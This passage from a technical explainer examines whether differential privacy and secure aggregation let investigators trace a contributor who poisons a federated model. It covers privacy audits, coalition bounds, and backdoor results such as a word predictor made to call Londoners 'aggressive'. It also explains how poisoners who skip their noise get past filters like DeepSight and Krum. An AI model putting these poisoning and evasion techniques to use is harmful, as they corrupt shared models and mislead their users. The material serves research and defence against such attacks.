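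Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma for memorised text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. This is reassuring for somebody whose address appears in one document, but it is much weaker evidence about a publisher that supplied thousands of documents with the same slant, because the test could detect only near-copies of individual passages.

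### Who adds the noise and who keeps the updates

When the unit is again a whole hospital, the guarantee still depends on where the noise is added. In software, the noise is usually given as a multiple of C rather than 2C, so σC denotes its standard deviation from here on. Suppose twenty hospitals choose σ = 10.

With central noise, the hospitals send exact updates and the coordinator adds noise of 10C to their sum. With distributed noise, each hospital adds a small share before sending. Independent noise adds up as the square root of the sum of squares, so each share must be 10C/√20, or about 2.2C. That is too little to hide one hospital's update, so distributed noise also needs secure aggregation. With local noise, each hospital adds the full 10C, which protects its update even if the coordinator reads the message.

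| Arrangement | Noise each hospital adds | What the coordinator receives | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | every exact update | 10C, added afterwards |
| Central with secure aggregation | none | the exact sum | 10C, added afterwards |
| Distributed with secure aggregation | 2.2C | the noisy sum | 10C |
| Local | 10C | a noisy version of every update | 45C |

A coordinator in the first row that keeps the updates can compute influence scores almost as it could without differential privacy, and the public guarantee still holds.

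Local noise also limits what the coordinator can detect, but the coordinator's files can still contain more evidence than the model does. After 100 rounds, the best possible test on the released models would catch a poisoner at most 3% of the time at α = 1%. A test on Hospital 7's noisy messages could reach 37%, because each message carries the noise of one hospital instead of twenty (own arithmetic).

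Google used central noise for the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models and reports that two of them also used secure aggregation. For those two, Google's server received exact sums but no individual updates. The guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) describes a hardware alternative. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that its operator cannot look into, sums the updates and adds the noise before the server receives anything.

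With central noise, an investigator can trace a contributor only if the coordinator decided in advance to keep the updates. Coordinators normally don't keep them. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes the normal practice, in which an update exists only briefly before the server combines it with others.

### Why small consortia rarely protect a whole member

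Noise of σC on the sum becomes σC/n on the average of n updates. With σ = 10, that is 0.83C per coordinate for twelve hospitals and 0.001C for 10,000 phones (own arithmetic). In a model with a million parameters, an update of length C has a typical coordinate of about 0.001C. The noise is about that large for the phones and over 800 times larger for the hospitals. Training over many rounds can average out some of the noise, but hardly enough to make up for a factor of 800.

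Xu and colleagues have evidence that accuracy depends on the noise on the average, rather than the noise on the sum. They trained models with 500 phones per round and σ = 0.54, and again with 6,500 phones per round and σ = 7. The noise on the average was about 0.0011C in both cases. On more than three language tasks, the larger groups gave similar or slightly better final accuracy, despite thirteen times as much noise on the sum. A keyboard company can therefore get a stronger guarantee by recruiting more phones, but a hospital consortium can't recruit enough participants to do the same.

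The table puts the two Google systems next to a hypothetical consortium. The last column is own arithmetic.

| System | Privacy unit | Stated guarantee | Units per round | Noise on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | one device | ρ between 0.2 and 2 | 6,500 | 0.0011C |
| VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 518,000 | 0.0000012C |
| Twelve hospitals, σ = 10 | one hospital | ε = 4.4, δ = 0.00001 after 100 rounds | 12 | 0.83C |

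The ρ in the first row comes from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise ρ = μ²/2, so μ lies between 0.63 and 2, and ε lies between about 2.6 and 10 at δ = 0.00001 (own arithmetic). VaultGemma's ε is smaller, but Gboard's guarantee protects a contributor far better because it covers everything that one device sends. Gboard's training algorithm also doesn't rely on random selection of devices, so a record of which phones took part doesn't weaken its guarantee.

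Even so, Gboard's weaker guarantees do not rule out evidence about a phone's contribution. At a false-positive rate of α = 1%, the best possible test would detect a phone's participation at most 4.5% of the time at ρ = 0.2 and 37% at ρ = 2. If the guarantee uses unbounded differential privacy, the limits for detecting a poisoned contribution are 14% and 95% (own arithmetic).

If twelve hospitals wanted no more noise on their average than Gboard has, they could add noise of only 0.013C to the sum, which a single hospital can move by C. The ε for one round would be above 3,000. A medical model may tolerate much more noise than a keyboard model, but even a hundred times as much would give μ = 7.7 after 100 rounds, and at that level the best test would almost never miss (own arithmetic).

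More patients per hospital may not help either. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound on the training error when privacy protects each contributor as a whole. With no malicious contributors, the bound is proportional to d · log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of contributors. It does not depend on the number of records per contributor, because in the worst case each contributor holds many copies of a single record. Going from 12 contributors to 10,000 lowers the bound by a factor of about 700,000 (own arithmetic). Real hospitals are not the worst case, and more patients do make an honest hospital's update more accurate, but they do not offset the noise that another hospital adds.

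Many companies don't use differential privacy at all. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) reports that firms are reluctant to use it when only a few of them train together, as in the MELLODDY consortium. These firms want to protect everything about their data, but there are too few of them to offset the noise this requires. They could instead apply differential privacy to individual records or choose a large ε, but either option can leave a contributing firm traceable.

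### Measuring the evidence that remains

To find out how much evidence a training procedure really leaves, researchers run privacy audits. An auditor plants a known record or contributor, called a canary, in some training runs and leaves it out of others. The auditor then tries to tell the runs apart. If the test detects the canary in a fraction TPR of the runs that include it, and gives a false alarm in a fraction FPR of the others, then ε must be at least

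ε̂ = ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

This is the earlier ceiling on detection, solved for ε. For example, if a test has a 40% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, ε is at least ln 8, about 2.1, when δ is negligible. Auditors normally use cautious confidence limits for both rates, so the number of runs limits how high a lower bound on ε they can establish. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with 500 runs of each kind and 99% confidence, even a perfect test gives a lower bound of only 4.54.

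*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that if an audit's estimate ε̂ is above the stated ε, that is evidence that the procedure violates its guarantee. An estimate below the stated ε is harder to interpret, because either there is no evidence of a violation or the test is too weak to find it.

The 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues is close to the hospital case because they planted a backdoor. They first tried an ordinary one, a white square in the corner of the image. On pictures of clothing, clipping without added noise reduced the measured ε to 0.11 or less. So they designed a poisoned record that pushes the model in the direction in which the honest data vary least. They planted up to eight copies and divided the result by the number of copies, as group privacy requires. On shopping records, with a stated ε of 4, this gave a measured ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from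 an existing test for whether a record was in the training data.

Random starting parameters hid some of the evidence. On the clothing pictures, again with ε = 4, the measured values were between 0.71 and 0.89 when every run started from the same parameters, and between 0.08 and 0.54 when the parameters were chosen at random, as usual. An investigator would therefore want the consortium to have saved the starting model.

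In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the model's starting parameters to make a record as detectable as possible. They then measured ε without looking inside the model. With a stated ε of 10, they measured 6.95 on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 4.96 on the full data set.

### Planting a whole contributor

Audits that plant a contributor are more informative for a consortium. In CANIFE, a rogue contributor holds a single example, the canary, and an optimisation procedure adjusts it until its update is at right angles to the other contributors' updates. Maddock and colleagues then freeze the model and run 100 mock rounds, including the rogue contributor in each with probability one half. In each round, they take the dot product of the noisy sum and the canary's update. The other updates contribute almost nothing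 because they are at right angles to the canary's, so the result is near zero when the canary is absent and near C² when it is present.

This gave a measured ε of about 6 for the whole run on celebrity photographs, with 100 contributors per round and a stated ε of 50. Detection was easier with fewer contributors. In a simple test with 64 contributors holding one image each, the standard deviation was 0.423 for the added noise and 0.478 for the auditor's results, so almost nothing else obscured the canary.

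Andrew and colleagues avoid repeated training by adding 1,000 canary contributors to one run, each of which sends a random update of length C. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the canaries hardly interfere with each other or with honest contributors. The auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the model. For a canary that took no part, this cosine approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.0005 for the 4.1 million parameters in their main experiment.

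That experiment trained a word-prediction model on posts by 341,000 users, each of whom took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. When the stated ε was 100, the estimated ε was 89.4 for an auditor who saw every round and 1.18 for one who saw only the final model. In a smaller test with 3,383 users, the estimates were 17.9 and 1.20 for a stated ε of 33.8. The intermediate models can help an investigator far more than the final model. Estimates also rose sharply when the same canary took part several times, which is relevant to a hospital that takes part in every round.

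In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (September 2026) audited Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text. A server proposes candidate texts, each user votes for those closest to their own, and the server uses noisy vote counts to choose which candidates to keep. The auditor replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with probes aimed at one user. The strongest canary was an invented user whose records were random strings, and the weakest test used a real user and no probes.

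| Audit | Planted item | What the auditor sees | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | up to 8 copies of a poisoned record | final model | 4 | 0.46 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | one record | final model's outputs | 10 | 4.96 to 7.21 |
| Maddock and colleagues | contributor with one crafted example | noisy sums | 50 | about 6 |
| Andrew and colleagues | contributors with random updates | every round | 100 | 89.4 |
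| Andrew and colleagues | contributors with random updates | final model | 100 | 1.18 |
| Aketi and colleagues | invented user with random strings | noisy vote counts | 1.695 | 1.09 to 1.11 |
| Aketi and colleagues | real user, no probes | noisy vote counts | 1.695 | 0.25 to 0.27 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because some values are lower limits with a stated confidence, while the figures from Andrew and colleagues are estimates. One of those estimates (382 for a stated ε of 300) exceeded the theoretical maximum.

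Several of these results depend on how many honest contributors surround the canary, and a formula from Aketi and colleagues explains why. If a canary adds the vector v to the noisy result, its signal strength is

μ_eff = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), with Σ = Σ_users + (σC)² I.

The second term of Σ is the noise the consortium adds on purpose. The first is the natural variation among the other users, which also hides the canary but doesn't count towards the stated ε. Suppose each honest update varies by 0.3C (an invented figure) in the direction of the poison and the added noise is 7C. With 6,500 phones, the natural variation is 24C and the total is 25C, so most of the concealment comes from this variation. With nineteen honest hospitals, the total is 7.1C, barely more than the added noise (own arithmetic). More of the stated ε should therefore show up as real evidence in a small consortium than in a large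 one.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show that the measured ε can fall sharply while the stated ε stays the same. They note that earlier audits of DP-SGD had come within about 30% of the stated ε under a broad range of assumptions. When they add a filter that removes unusual records during training, the measured ε drops to about zero in some tests, with only a slight loss of accuracy. They allow that either the filtered procedure leaks less than the theory predicts or existing audits are missing something. Their main results assume that whoever trains the model computes the gradients and publishes only the final version, but in joint training a poisoner computes its own updates and can send whatever it likes.

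### What an auditor knows and an investigator doesn't

An auditor wants the canary to be found, while a poisoner wants to blend in. The results of Aketi and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Choosing both the user and the probes raised the measured ε from 0.25 to 1.1, which corresponds to an increase in the likelihood ratio from about 1.3 to about 3.0, when the guarantee would allow 5.4 (own arithmetic). Probes that paraphrased a real user's own texts gave an ε of at most 0.68, or a ratio of about 2.

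The auditor also knows exactly what was planted. The best test for Gaussian noise measures the noisy update along the direction from the honest update to the poisoned one, and the auditor can calculate this direction, having made the canary. An investigator who has only a slide with a speck and a wrong label can use the gradient of the loss on that slide as a guess at the direction. If the cosine of the angle between her guess and the true direction is 0.3, she keeps only 0.3 of the signal. With μ = 3, her chance of catching the poisoner at α = 1% then falls from 75% to about 8% (own arithmetic).

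The auditor also has an advantage in being able to run many trials. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 clean and 500 poisoned models just to choose a threshold, and Aketi and colleagues simulated a million trials with each canary and a million without. The investigator has one training run and no clean copy to compare it with. She also has to choose among twenty hospitals, while an auditor only has to determine whether one known canary was included.

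A measured ε therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on her chance of tracing the contributor. She may do worse than the auditor for all these reasons, or better if the audit used a weak test. Her chance is much better if Hospital 7's poisoned images are found on a seized computer. With those images and the saved models w_t, she can estimate the update that the hospital would have sent in each round, although the images themselves would probably be better evidence than anything in the model.

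## Does the privacy that hides a poisoner also weaken the poison?

The inequality that limits how often an investigator can catch Hospital 7 also limits how often Hospital 7's backdoor can work. Take a fixed set of tumour slides that carry the white speck, and say that the backdoor works if the finished model calls at least half of them normal. Let p₀ be the probability of this when all twenty hospitals are honest, and p the probability when Hospital 7 poisons. If the privacy unit is a whole hospital, then

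p ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ.

With p₀ = 0.001, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, Hospital 7 can raise the probability from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. So unless ε is large, the noise that hides a single hospital's contribution from the investigator also prevents that hospital from reliably planting a behaviour that would almost never arise by chance.

The two limits match because checking whether the backdoor works is itself a test for poisoning. An investigator who accused Hospital 7 whenever the backdoor worked would have a false accusation rate of p₀ and a detection rate of p. But she would also accuse Hospital 7 if Hospital 12 had planted the backdoor. When ε is large enough for a reliable backdoor, an investigator can therefore learn from the model that somebody poisoned it without learning who did.

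### How many contributors a reliable backdoor needs

A coalition is a group of contributors who poison together. By group privacy, k of them can multiply p₀ by at most e^(kε) when δ = 0. A coalition that wants its backdoor to work with probability p therefore needs

k ≥ ln(p/p₀)/ε.

If p = 0.9, p₀ = 0.001 and ε = 1, then ln(p/p₀)/ε = ln 900 ≈ 6.8, so the coalition needs at least seven members (my calculation).

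The limit on the attackers is tighter than this when the noise is Gaussian. If one hospital's signal strength is μ, then k hospitals can move the sum k times as far, so p ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ). The table compares the two limits for p₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001. The coalition columns show the smallest group that could reach a 90% chance of success (my calculation).

| ε for one hospital | Best chance for one hospital, any procedure | Best chance for one hospital, Gaussian noise | Smallest coalition, any procedure | Smallest coalition, Gaussian noise |
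|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8% | 1 | 3 |

Seven participants would be a third of the hospital consortium, and corrupting that many vetted institutions would be hard. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, seven is about 0.1%. Where anybody can join, one person can pose as all seven. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) quotes underground prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so seven accounts would have cost at most $3.50.

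### Why one working backdoor settles little

An investigator needs to know p₀ to use these limits, and she rarely will. To show with 95% confidence that p₀ is below 0.001, she would need about 3,000 training runs on clean data, none of which produced the behaviour. A wrong guess changes the minimum coalition size only logarithmically. If honest training produces the behaviour 5% of the time, perhaps because one hospital's scanner leaves white specks on healthy slides, the minimum at ε = 1 falls from seven to three. If p₀ is one in a million, it rises to fourteen (own arithmetic).

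She also has to choose the trigger before she looks at the model. Suppose she tries 10,000 patterns, each with a 0.1% chance of fooling an honestly trained model. About ten will work even if nobody poisoned anything. The event that some small pattern makes the model output "normal" then has a p₀ close to 1, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The pathologist's slide has a milder version of this problem, since she noticed it among thousands of others because the model got it wrong.

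The limits also describe how often an attack would succeed over many training runs, but the consortium has only one model. Suppose the investigator initially gave a 1% probability to a lone poisoner and 0.01% to a coalition able to succeed 90% of the time, then found that the backdoor works. With ε = 1 and p₀ = 0.001, the probability that everyone was honest is still 89%, compared with 8% for the coalition and 2.5% for the lone poisoner. But if she had also given an initial probability of 0.1% to a poisoner who escaped the clipping and succeeded 90% of the time, that explanation would rise to 45%, making it almost as likely as a backdoor that arose by chance (own arithmetic). So a working backdoor under a tight guarantee is a reason to check that the guarantee was in force.

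### A theorem about poisoned records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a more general limit. Their attacker knows all the training data and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise actually drawn, and can change k records. A cost function C scores each possible model, with low values for models the attacker likes. J is the expected cost over the noise. If C is never negative and δ = 0,

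J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative cost C is the area under the curve of Pr[C > a] for a ≥ 0. Each point on the curve is a probability, so under differential privacy, changing one record can shrink it, and therefore the whole area, by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k records can shrink the area by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records to divide the expected cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, that means at least seven records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth (own arithmetic).

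For costs that are never positive, the theorem gives J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean). If C is −1 when the backdoor works and 0 otherwise, this becomes p ≤ e^(kε) · p₀. This is the coalition limit, except that k counts records instead of hospitals.

The protection is weaker when δ is above zero. If δ = 0, an attacker cannot reduce a positive expected cost to zero, however many records they poison. If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the expected cost without poisoning is half the maximum, the theorem no longer rules out reducing the cost to zero once the attacker poisons twelve records (own calculation).

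Ma and colleagues then attacked two kinds of private training. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, while output perturbation trains normally and adds noise to the finished parameters. Their attack selected a set number of records and adjusted them by gradient descent, and its strongest version averaged over simulated noise. In an artificial task with 317 records and ε = 0.1, they tried to push the model towards chosen parameters. The attacker's loss, which is lower when the model is closer to those parameters, was 3.43 when they altered 10 records and 1.20 when they altered all of them.

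One of their tests resembles the hospital case. Using records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again with ε = 0.1, they tried to make the model classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. Against both kinds of noise, altering at most 100 records brought the expected loss on the false labels below 0.69, the value for a model undecided between the two labels. In a separate test with 100 altered records, the attack grew stronger as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

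None of the attacks came close to the theoretical limit, which at ε = 0.1 and k = 100 would let the cost fall to 0.005% of its clean value (own arithmetic). Ma and colleagues suggest that the limit may be loose for particular training methods or that a better attack may exist.

Later work turned such limits into certificates for joint training. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) covers both whole contributors and single records. More privacy gave stronger certified limits on what an attack could achieve, but did not always strengthen the guarantee that a prediction would stay the same. For example, if repeated training with ε = 1 labels a slide wrongly 15% of the time, one poisoner can raise this to 41% at most, so most runs still get it right. At ε = 0.5, the poisoner can multiply the error rate by at most 1.65, but if the extra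 noise has already raised it to 35%, poisoning could take it to 58%, which is more than half the runs (own arithmetic). Research on certificates continues in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

### What clipping and noise did to real backdoors

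Researchers tried differential privacy against backdoors before much of this theory existed, with mixed results. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attack stayed effective under clipping and noise when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic. They trained a model on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 contributors per round, and put one attacker in every round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping changed few of them. A limit of 5 didn't stop the attack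 by itself, but adding a little noise helped. They chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, and it was too small to give meaningful privacy.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the experiment with real privacy guarantees. Each round included 24 of the 2,400 contributors, one of them the attacker. In their tests, "central" noise protected a whole contributor. Contributors added "local" noise during their own training, and it protected single records.

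| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping to length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping to length 5, weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping to length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |

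Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than the earlier methods. In this table, however, clipping to length 3 did almost as well as central noise with ε = 3 and reduced accuracy far less. This helps tracing, because a coordinator that keeps the updates can clip them without losing the evidence.

Clipping worked less well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, while central noise with ε = 2.8 cut it to 8%. On text, even noise sometimes failed. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a backdoor tied to rare words that still succeeded about 75% of the time under enough noise to harm the main task.

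One text result from Naseri and colleagues is hard to reconcile with its stated privacy guarantee. They trained a word predictor on Reddit comments, and the attacker wanted it to complete "people in London are" with "aggressive". With central noise and ε = 1.2, it did so 40% of the time. If the guarantee covered this attacker, a model trained without the attack would have to choose "aggressive" at least 12% of the time (own arithmetic), which is implausible. A likely explanation is that they calculated ε assuming random selection from about 51,500 users, while the experiment put the attacker in every round. A hospital that joins every round would be in the same position as the attacker.

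More attackers also did more damage. With 100 contributors, ten of them malicious, central noise with ε = 3 left the backdoor working 20% of the time, compared with 67% without a defence. This is more protection than the formal limit guarantees, since a factor of e^30, about ten trillion, is too large to be a useful bound.

### When contributors protect themselves

All the calculations for whole hospitals depend on Hospital 7's update being clipped. If the coordinator does the clipping, the limit on Hospital 7's influence holds whatever it sends. If hospitals clip their own updates and add their own noise, the limit applies only to hospitals that follow the rules. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip local noise while everyone else applied it, the backdoor worked better than when nobody added noise.

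Suppose each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 10C to each of a million parameters. An honest message is then about 10,000C long, and almost all of that is noise. A dishonest hospital can send a message of the same length that is entirely poison, and a check on length will not catch it. If the coordinator keeps the messages and later finds the trigger, this message will stand out, because honest noise in any single direction is only about 10C. A push of 10C in one round is much harder to detect. It is ten times the influence C that an honest hospital is allowed, yet even a test that knows the exact direction would catch it only 9% of the time at a false accusation rate of 1% (own arithmetic). Repeating the push over 100 rounds would make it detectable. If secure aggregation hides the individual messages, even a huge push is visible only in the sum, which doesn't show which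 hospital sent it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, compared poisoners who apply the noise with poisoners who skip it. They trained models on handwritten digits, with 30 contributors per round and record-level noise that the contributors added themselves (ε = 5). They ran filters meant to throw out malicious updates. DeepSight looks at how the contributors' models behave, Flame groups updates by the angles between them, and Krum drops updates far from the rest. The table gives results with six poisoners per round.

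| Filter | Poisoners add noise: backdoor success | Malicious / honest updates kept | Poisoners skip noise: backdoor success | Malicious / honest updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | all | 100% | all |
| DeepSight | 96% | 100% / 100% | 11% | 4% / 100% |
| Flame | 69% | 37% / 59% | 11% | 2% / 70% |
| Krum | 77% | 36% / 57% | 100% | 98% / 42% |

DeepSight removed nearly every malicious update that lacked noise and none that had it. When poisoners skipped the noise, Krum tended to keep their updates and reject honest ones, presumably because the malicious updates lay close together while noise scattered the honest ones. With only two poisoners and no filter, adding the noise cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 41%, so the noise that hides a small group also weakens its attack. Li and colleagues also designed a coordinated attack that avoids most of this loss. It succeeded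 90.3% of the time on average against six filters, and the countermeasures they tried substantially reduced accuracy or privacy.

In a simple example, 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no survey. Each sends their true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%, which gives ε = 0.2. A change of one percentage point in the true share of yes answers moves the share of yes messages by a tenth of a point, so the analyst multiplies changes in the messages by ten to estimate changes in the true answers. If 100 people lie about their answer but randomise honestly, they shift the estimate by about one point. If they skip the randomising and send "yes" where they would have sent "no", they shift it by ten (own arithmetic). The analyst can't single out any of them, because about half the honest participants also sent "yes".

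Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that every locally private protocol is vulnerable to manipulation when each person sends one message without seeing the others'. If m of n participants are dishonest, they can shift an average by roughly m/(εn), compared with m/n if they only lie about their data. For frequencies of d different items, the shift is roughly m√d/(εn). With 10,000 items and ε = 1, that is about a hundred times what lying achieves, and around 1% of participants could make the results worthless. For averages of gradients, the case nearest to joint training, the fraction needed to do the same is of the order of ε. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors and apply to a single round.

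Cao and colleagues give exact figures for fake users who promote chosen items. In one protocol they studied, a user sends one bit per item. The bit for the user's true item is 1 with probability ½, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A fake user sets the bits of all r target items to 1 and adds enough random ones to look normal. If fake users make up a fraction β of the total and the targets' true combined frequency is f, the estimated frequency rises by

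β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1).

Fake users who lie only about their item and otherwise follow the protocol gain β(1 − f), whatever ε is. The table assumes one target item with a true frequency (f) of 1% and a 5% share of fake users (β). I calculated its values from these formulas.

| ε | Gain from lying only | Gain from ignoring the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 16 points |
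| 0.1 | 5 points | 105 points |

In the last row, the item's estimated frequency exceeds 100%. Stronger privacy for honest users makes this attack more effective, the opposite of what happens when the coordinator enforces the clipping. In the related task of finding the most popular items, fake users making up 5% of the total pushed ten randomly chosen target items into the top 15 on all three data sets.

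Attackers who promoted many items at once were easier to catch. With ten targets and ε = 1, Cao and colleagues found almost all the fake users in this protocol, and removing them cut a gain of 1.58 to nearly zero. An honest user would have all ten target bits set to 1 only about twice in a million. With one target, though, 27% of honest users without that item would still have its bit set to 1 (own arithmetic). For this case, Cao and colleagues propose detecting the promoted item, which exposes the attack but doesn't identify the fake users. Against another protocol, fake users kept a gain of 0.43 even after two countermeasures. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes a new statistical detector because the earlier one covered only one attack and raised many false alarms. It also concedes that detection is not always possible against attackers who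 adapt.

Cheu and colleagues recommend either forcing participants to randomise correctly, for example by having their devices attest to the software they run, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted coordinator. Cryptographic proofs can also enforce clipping on an update that nobody sees.

### What a coalition leaves behind

When the clipping holds, a coalition large enough to succeed can leave strong evidence that it exists. Seven poisoners at ε = 1 can make the observed model up to e^7, or about 1,097, times as likely as it would be if everyone were honest. But the original guarantee still protects each member, however obvious the coalition is. Even if the investigator knows what the other nineteen hospitals did, the likelihood ratio for Hospital 7 alone is at most e.

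Identifying the whole group is harder still. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven hospitals out of twenty, and 91 of the alternatives to any given group differ from it by a single swap. At ε = 1, evidence from the model can make each of those 91 less likely relative to the right group by a factor of at most e². If all groups were equally suspect beforehand, that evidence could raise the right group's probability to at most 1.3% (own arithmetic).

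Information from outside the model can turn joint evidence into evidence against individuals. Suppose seven of the hospitals use the same IT supplier, and an intruder at the supplier would have poisoned the updates of all seven or none. The investigator initially gives this attack a 1% probability and has no other reason to suspect the seven. Because their cases are linked, evidence from the model can multiply the odds that all seven sent poisoned updates by up to 1,097. That could raise the probability for Hospital 7 from 1% to 92%, compared with at most 2.7% without the link to the other six (own arithmetic).

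## What can be traced when only the sum of updates is visible?

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the exact sum of the hospitals' updates in each round, with no added noise, but hides what each hospital sent. Whether an investigator can still find the poisoner depends mostly on whether the same hospitals take part in every round.

### How the masks cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) describe the standard protocol, SecAgg, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which often disconnect halfway through a round. It is still in use. Flower, a federated-learning framework, includes SecAgg and a variant among its protocols, according to its documentation page *Secure Aggregation Protocols*.

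The protocol works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit R, like hours on a clock. Here R is 100, and the three updates from the first example, written in hundredths, are 6, −2 and 2. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. Hospitals 1 and 2 draw 37, 1 and 3 draw 81, and 2 and 3 draw 54. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

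| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message (wrapped at 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +37 +81 | 24 |
| 2 | −2 | −37 +54 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | −81 −54 | 67 |

The messages add up to 106, which wraps to 6, the true sum. In a real run, every parameter needs its own mask, so each pair agrees on a short random seed, which both sides expand into a list of masks.

If Hospital 1 loses its connection before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 82 instead of 0, because nothing cancels the 37 and the 81. To allow for this, each hospital starts the round by splitting its secret key into shares and giving one to every other hospital. Any t hospitals can rebuild the key from their shares, but fewer than t learn nothing about it. The remaining hospitals send the coordinator their shares, and it rebuilds Hospital 1's masks and removes them.

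If Hospital 1's message was only late, this would let the coordinator remove the masks and read the update. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask and gives the others shares of its seed too. The others release shares of the key for a hospital that dropped out, or shares of the second seed for one that stayed. Honest hospitals never release both for the same hospital.

In principle, the hospitals could break that last rule on purpose to investigate a suspect. Bonawitz and colleagues set t above two thirds, or at least 14 of the 20 hospitals, to protect against a coordinator that colludes with some of them. If the coordinator had saved Hospital 7's masked message and 14 hospitals had kept their shares, together they could unmask that update. But Hospital 7 could have handed out false shares of its key. Nobody would have noticed as long as it stayed connected, because the protocol only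 rebuilds the keys of hospitals that drop out.

### Why one sum cannot identify the sender

Suppose the 6 in the example was poison. The masked messages don't help the coordinator tell whether it came from Hospital 1 or Hospital 3. If the two had swapped updates, Hospital 1's update would have been 2 and Hospital 3's would have been 6. With a shared mask of 85 instead of 81, Hospital 1's message would then have been 2 + 37 + 85, which wraps to 24, and Hospital 3's would have been 6 − 85 − 54, which wraps to 67. These are the same messages as before, and a mask of 85 was exactly as likely as 81.

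The messages are therefore equally likely under both accounts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, the ratio could have been as high as e², or about 7.4. To tell the hospitals apart, the investigator needs information from outside the sum, for example that only Hospital 1 has a scanner that leaves white specks. She can also ask every hospital except the suspect to disclose its update. If they all do so truthfully, she can subtract their updates from the sum to get the suspect's.

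Seizing the coordinator's computers would not help an investigator with a warrant, who would be in the same position as an attacker who breaks into the server. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) note in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, an earlier version of the work, that such an attacker gains nothing if the break-in happens after the hospitals have exchanged keys, even if the server logged every message.

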